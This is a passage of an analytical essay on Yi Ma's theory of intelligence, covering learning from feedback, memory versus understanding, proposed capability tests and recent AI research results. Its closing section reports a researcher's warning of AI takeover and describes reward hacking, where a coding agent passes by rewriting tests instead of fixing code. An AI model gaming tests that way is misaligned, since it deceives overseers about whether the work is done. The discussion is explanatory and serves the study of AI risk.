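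Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, also separates knowledge from intelligence. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as the slope of a system's capability over time, not its height. IQ originally worked a bit like this, because a ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 had learned as much as an average twelve-year-old. Babies start out with similar abilities, so how much a person can do is a good guide to how fast they learn. According to Wang, this isn't true of computers, because a programmer can give a computer almost any initial abilities. On this view, a bar exam shows only what a language model has stored, even though the same exam shows that a law student can learn.

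The first part of Ma's argument is hard to dispute, at least for knowledge that comes from observation. But the textbook's further claim that no knowledge "is truly generalizable" is too strong. Engineers have used Newton's laws to send spacecraft to places nobody had observed up close. Ma's own principle of parsimony assumes that structure found in old data will turn up in new data, since otherwise there would be no point in learning it. He presumably means that no body of knowledge covers everything.

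The ability to revise isn't always enough either. The learner in the numerical example can follow a value that jumps once, but if the value alternated between 10 and 20, the learner would always be behind, and one that expected the alternation would easily do better. Any method of learning works better in some worlds than in others. Ma accepts a version of this, because he thinks intelligence works by first finding what is easy to learn.

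The weakest step in Ma's argument is the assumption that knowledge is separate from the ability to revise it. Knowledge can include methods. Someone who learns how to run a controlled experiment gains knowledge and also gets better at correcting the rest of what they know. A model that memorised everything people have written would have memorised a great deal about how to find and fix mistakes, though it might or might not be able to use those methods when it needs them. Ma's conclusion holds for a model that only recalls things. Whether today's models are like that has to be tested by experiment and can't be settled by the definition.

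### Thermostats, genes and language models

A thermostat has feedback but doesn't learn. It measures an error and acts on it, but nothing stored in the thermostat changes. By Ma's definition, an intelligent system has to use its errors to change what it has stored. A thermostat that learned how fast the house warms up, and switched the heating on earlier as a result, would therefore have a little intelligence. Ma would probably accept this, since he and his 2022 co-authors think an ant is arguably more intelligent than any legged robot.

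Evolution is harder to describe as learning from mistakes, because a species improves without any organism in it predicting something, computing an error and rewriting its genes. *An Informal Introduction* counts evolution as intelligence anyway, because the species' DNA changes in response to feedback. It describes species as relying on closed-loop feedback, while the textbook's last chapter calls the early form of learning "open-loop reinforcement". The two chapters seem to describe different things. A genome alone is open-loop because it can't revise itself, but it forms a closed loop together with the environment that selects it.

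The same ambiguity affects language models. Pre-training uses error feedback, through gradient descent, and needs no human labels because the next fragment of text is the answer. In his last chapter, Ma accepts that the technique corrects errors but objects that it is inefficient, since it updates the whole model at once by brute force, which would take too many resources in nature. "Open-loop" accurately describes the model only after training, when its parameters stop changing.

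Even then, the model may correct itself within a task. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Its parameters stay fixed, but its input now includes the failed program and the error message, and its next attempt takes them into account. The lesson is lost if this text is discarded when the task ends, so many agents keep notes in a file and read them at the start of the next task.

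By Ma's definition, an agent and its notes file together are a closed-loop system, at least for whatever the notes can hold, even though the model itself doesn't change. The learner in the numerical example also has a fixed part. Its rule, "add half the error", never changes, and it learns only by overwriting one number. An agent could do the same in its notes file, writing 15, then 17.5, then 18.75.

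The main limitation of notes is how much they can hold. An agent can write down that a customer has moved or that a certain command deletes files. Notes are much less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a new kind of object, so somebody still has to change the agent's parameters to teach it those. The agent may also misread its notes or write down the wrong lesson.

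### Who runs the outer loop

Ma replies that people do the important correcting through "artificial selection", in which they decide what counts as a failure and which version to keep. On this view, an agent that fixes its own code works inside a larger loop that people run.

Research on continual learning, which means learning new things in sequence without losing old ones, partly supports Ma. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material can ruin what it knew before. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% with a common method that trains a small add-on. It fell by only 11% when they gave the model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the few most specific to the new facts. So ordinary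 models are bad at revising what they know, as Ma says, and the remedy resembles the "highly localized and sparse" updating that his textbook recommends.

Models can also take over part of the correcting. In a 2025 method called SEAL, by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a language model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. A second process rewards it for writing notes that lead to better answers later. Without access to the passage, the model answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. The model was changing its own parameters, which Ma says open-loop models can't do. But people chose the passages and questions, and the model tended to forget earlier passages as it studied new ones.

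Two results from January 2026 go further. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues had a model answer questions with the help of a worked example, then trained it to give similar answers without the example. The model learned several skills one after another with little forgetting. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept training a model while it worked on a single hard problem, using the scores of its own attempts, and it improved on the best known results in mathematics and in writing fast code. People still supplied the examples in the first case and the scoring rule in the second.

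So the evidence supports a narrower claim than Ma's. Models can correct errors, including by changing their own parameters, but people have mostly set the goals and decided which changes to keep. This doesn't obviously count against the models. Animals don't choose their goals from scratch either, since evolution gave them hunger and pain, and Ma doesn't call a cat open-loop for that reason.

The outer loop does not have to consist of people, either. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, cutting the training time by 1%. That is a small step, and engineers chose the target. But if models also did the rest of the testing and selecting, each generation would correct the next without human help. No single model would need to revise itself, just as no single worm did, and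 Ma already counts what happened to the worms as intelligence.

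## What the lectures say about today's AI, and how it holds up

Ma distinguishes correcting mistakes from understanding. A language model that kept learning forever might still only be memorising text. He suspects that today's models, however fluent, only memorise.

### A record of a record

Ma gives his reasons in the December 2025 interview on Machine Learning Street Talk. People learn about the world through their senses, and language is a code they developed to share a small part of what they learned. Most of what people know is never put into words, because most of the brain deals with sight and movement. For example, a cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how.

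A text is already a compressed record of somebody's experience. A language model compresses it again by looking for statistical structure, a method suited to raw data such as pixels. A brain that does this with what the eyes take in finds structure in the world, but a network that does it with text may find only structure in the text. The network may then store and regenerate sentences without connecting them to the things they describe. "We pretend that is understanding," Ma says, and adds that it probably isn't.

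*Open Problems and Directions about Intelligence* bases the same verdict on the difference between induction and deduction. Induction goes from cases already seen to new ones and gives at best a high probability, while deduction derives what must be true. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a purely inductive learner would confidently predict another prime at n = 40. But a line of algebra shows that the value there is 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41, which is not prime. Ma and his co-authors think that existing models reason only inductively, and that a model's apparent deductions may be patterns it picked up from many worked solutions.

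The lectures also argue that nobody can learn causes from a data distribution alone. Barometers fall before storms, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. This argument is weaker for text than for pictures, because text includes people's reports of what happened when they tried such interventions.

Ma is no more impressed by systems that generate video or three-dimensional scenes. He says a rotating scene looks like understanding because the viewer's brain recognises objects in it, such as a cup or a hand, while the machine has only points in space. He describes a test of leading models on simple questions about which object was to the left of or behind another. Most did worse than random guessing, and only Google's and OpenAI's models did slightly better. The tested models are now several generations old, so the result is poor evidence about current ones.

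Ma acknowledges in the interview that his verdict would be conclusive only if somebody knew what understanding adds to memory, which he says is still an open question. He compares it to P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People suspect a difference there too, but no one has proved it or ruled it out.

Ma has a guess about how memory might turn into abstraction. As rain falls on a pavement, the wet spots stay separate for a while and then suddenly join up. A memory might switch in the same way from storing separate dots to storing the line through them. "Maybe abstraction has something to do with that," he says. "I don't know." He believes people will eventually understand scientific intelligence and reproduce it in machines, but thinks nobody has much idea yet how it works.

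The raindrops point to a problem with his argument about text. Suppose a network's training text contains many sums. The network could store the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, which takes a million entries, or it could learn to add, which takes a hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. The rule is far shorter and also works for larger numbers. So by Ma's own principle of parsimony, a network that compresses text well enough should sometimes find the rule behind the text, even though the text is second-hand.

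### Four levels and three tests

To settle what a given system can do, Ma and his co-authors propose four levels of capability. These are different from the four historical stages, and three of them come with a test:

| Level | What the system can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn the distribution of some data and regenerate them | none |
| 2 | Keep learning by itself and correct what it knows from new observations | Wiener |
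| 3 | Understand and create abstract concepts, and apply them by deduction | Turing |
| 4 | Propose new hypotheses or conjectures and test them by experiment or proof | Popper |

The Wiener test would separate systems that correct themselves from those that passively receive corrections. Ma's version of the Turing test would check whether a system has grasped concepts such as equality, infinity or proof by contradiction, or has only memorised many examples of them. In the test Turing proposed in 1950, a judge instead exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A system would pass the Popper test by forming new theories and finding out whether they hold. That test is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation.

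Ma and his co-authors want a scientifically certified body with a sound protocol to run the tests, not a single judge or an arbitrary group of people. That is sensible, since fluent writing easily impresses people, but neither the body nor the protocols exist for these tests. They also don't set any tasks or pass marks.

The Wiener test is the closest to being usable. An evaluator could put a system in an environment whose rules change, forbid outside help and measure how quickly it recovers, but would first have to decide whether an agent's notes count as part of the system. To run the Turing test, an evaluator would have to answer the question that Ma calls open, because nobody can test for understanding without saying how it differs from memory. To run the Popper test, an evaluator would have to know what the system had already read, or they might mistake an obscure old idea for a new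 one.

The textbook's one concrete example is out of date. Ma and his co-authors write that the best language models still struggle to say whether 3.11 is larger or smaller than 3.9, but leading models no longer do. 3.11 is the smaller number, but it comes after 3.9 in software version numbering, so a model that relied on patterns in text could easily get the answer wrong. The question was also a poor test of understanding, because the answers to famous questions get into the training data.

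### The results of 2026

The results that bear most directly on Ma's verdict came in the autumn, after Version 2.0 of the textbook and the Seoul talk.

Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

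Level 1 can't easily explain this, because an open problem has no published solution to regenerate. The manuscripts are evidence for Level 3, since every step of a computer-checked proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. They are also evidence for the second half of Level 4, testing conjectures, but not for the first half, because the model was given the problems. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had a sign error, so the model, like human mathematicians, doesn't always apply the rules as rigorously as Ma would require.

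An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. The proof is relevant to the same two levels, and the conjecture again came from a person, Bernhard Riemann, who proposed it in 1859. It is less direct evidence about machines because the term "AI-assisted" doesn't specify which ideas came from the AI and which came from people.

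The credit is clearer for an algorithm that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on 23 November. It finds a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network, such as towns that need cable. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had known a method this fast since 1995, but it relied on random choices, and nobody could find one that didn't. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified the work themselves.

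Ma and his co-authors quote the physicist Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand". Strictly, this makes creating something necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient, so the algorithm doesn't prove that the model understood what it was doing. But an inability to create would have been good evidence against understanding, and Ma can no longer cite that evidence for this kind of work.

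*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the evidence on experiments. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, designing experiments and drawing conclusions while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The work covered the part of Level 4 where a scientist decides what to try next and what the outcome means. However, people still set the tasks, and AI experiments are much quicker to repeat than, for example, experiments on mice.

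None of these four results involves a machine inventing a concept as basic as infinity, or posing a question that mathematicians then took up, so that part of Ma's top two levels is still untested here. But the results do conflict with the order of the levels, which make more sense as separate abilities than as successive stages. A model with fixed parameters has trouble reaching Level 2, at least without its notes, yet such models do work that belongs to Levels 3 and 4. Similarly, a mathematician who lost the ability to form new long-term memories might still prove a theorem in an afternoon.

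### Can any result count against Ma?

Ma could reasonably reply that results don't reveal the mechanism behind them. When the interviewer compares intelligence to a company that builds roads, Ma says people can see the roads, meaning the theorems and theories, but don't know what in the brain produces them. He could accept all the proofs from the autumn and still say they came from an enormous memory, a lot of searching and a checker that threw out the failures. A success rate of one in eleven would fit that explanation, although most mathematicians do worse on open problems.

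This reply creates problems for Ma. A model that proposes proofs and a checker that rejects the bad ones together do what his own table of the four stages calls "theorize and falsify". The table gives no other mechanism for scientific intelligence, so Ma would have to say what the combination lacks. The reply also applies to people. If nobody knows the mechanism in the brain, Ma can judge whether a colleague understands a proof only from what the colleague says and does. And if no result could ever count against his claim, it would fail Popper's standard.

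Researchers can look inside a network, so some evidence does bear on the mechanism. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, using fewer than a third of the possible sums. At first it memorised those sums and failed on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get the others right. The researchers examined the network and found that it was turning the numbers into rotations around a circle and combining them. It had replaced a table of memorised sums with a rule, much like the raindrops in Ma's guess.

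In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. A list of moves is a second-hand record of a game, as text is a second-hand record of the world, but the network still formed a model of the board by compressing these lists.

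Both networks were tiny, so neither study settles what the largest models understand. But the studies do rule out the argument that a network trained to predict a record can learn only the record. A better experiment for Ma's Turing test would be to train a model only on mathematics from before the invention of imaginary numbers and see whether it came up with them. If it did, memory could hardly explain the result. Ma and his co-authors' case would be much stronger if they said in advance which such findings would change their minds.

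### Hype and black boxes

Ma is impatient with hype in both the lecture and the book. He and his co-authors propose certified tests partly because so many developers now claim that their systems match or surpass human intelligence. According to the translated summary of his January 2025 talk in Beijing, he said that people will exploit any black box (a system whose workings nobody can see) that has enough influence, and that scientists must therefore explain the technology.

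Ma and his colleagues derived the parts of CRATE, their family of transformer networks, from the rate reduction instead of finding them by trial and error. Each layer takes one step towards a more compact and better organised code. The University of Hong Kong describes a simpler example of the same approach. If a network has to compress pictures and treat a cat as the same cat wherever it appears in them, the mathematics leads to convolution, the sliding filter that engineers had long used because it worked.

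Ma says in the interview that individual parts of CRATE come to respond specifically to animals' legs, ears or faces, a pattern his group sees less clearly in the standard vision transformer. CRATE performs about as well as a standard vision transformer of similar size. But the group had the resources to scale it up only to roughly the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so it is far from explaining the systems people worry about. Knowing why a layer has its form also isn't enough to determine what a trained network has learned or what it will do with it.

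### Danger

Ma has a low opinion of current AI, but he doesn't call it harmless in the December interview, the textbook's closing chapter or the abstract for his Seoul talk, none of which discusses whether AI is dangerous. The Beijing remark is, if anything, a warning about people who take advantage of a technology that others don't understand.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has given a reason to fear AI that doesn't depend on whether it understands or only memorises. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

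If developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, the agent can earn the reward by fixing the program or by rewriting the tests. Training reinforces whichever it did, whether or not the agent understands what the tests are for. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way, through what Ma calls phylogenetic intelligence, and resistant bacteria are a legitimate concern for hospitals.

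A takeover would require much more than cheating on tests. A system would have to cope with unfamiliar situations while people tried to stop it. Ma's view matters here because models that could only regenerate what they had stored would probably fail at this, and three years would then look far too short. The autumn's results make that argument hard to rely on, since models solved problems that nobody had solved before. But these were mostly in mathematics, where a computer can check each step, and solving them is far from showing that models could outmanoeuvre people.

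Gaming would also be a problem for Ma's own tests. If a certificate were valuable, developers would train their models to earn it, so the certifying body would have to keep its questions secret and change them often. Wiener, whose programme Ma wants to revive, described the underlying difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that people who build a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.
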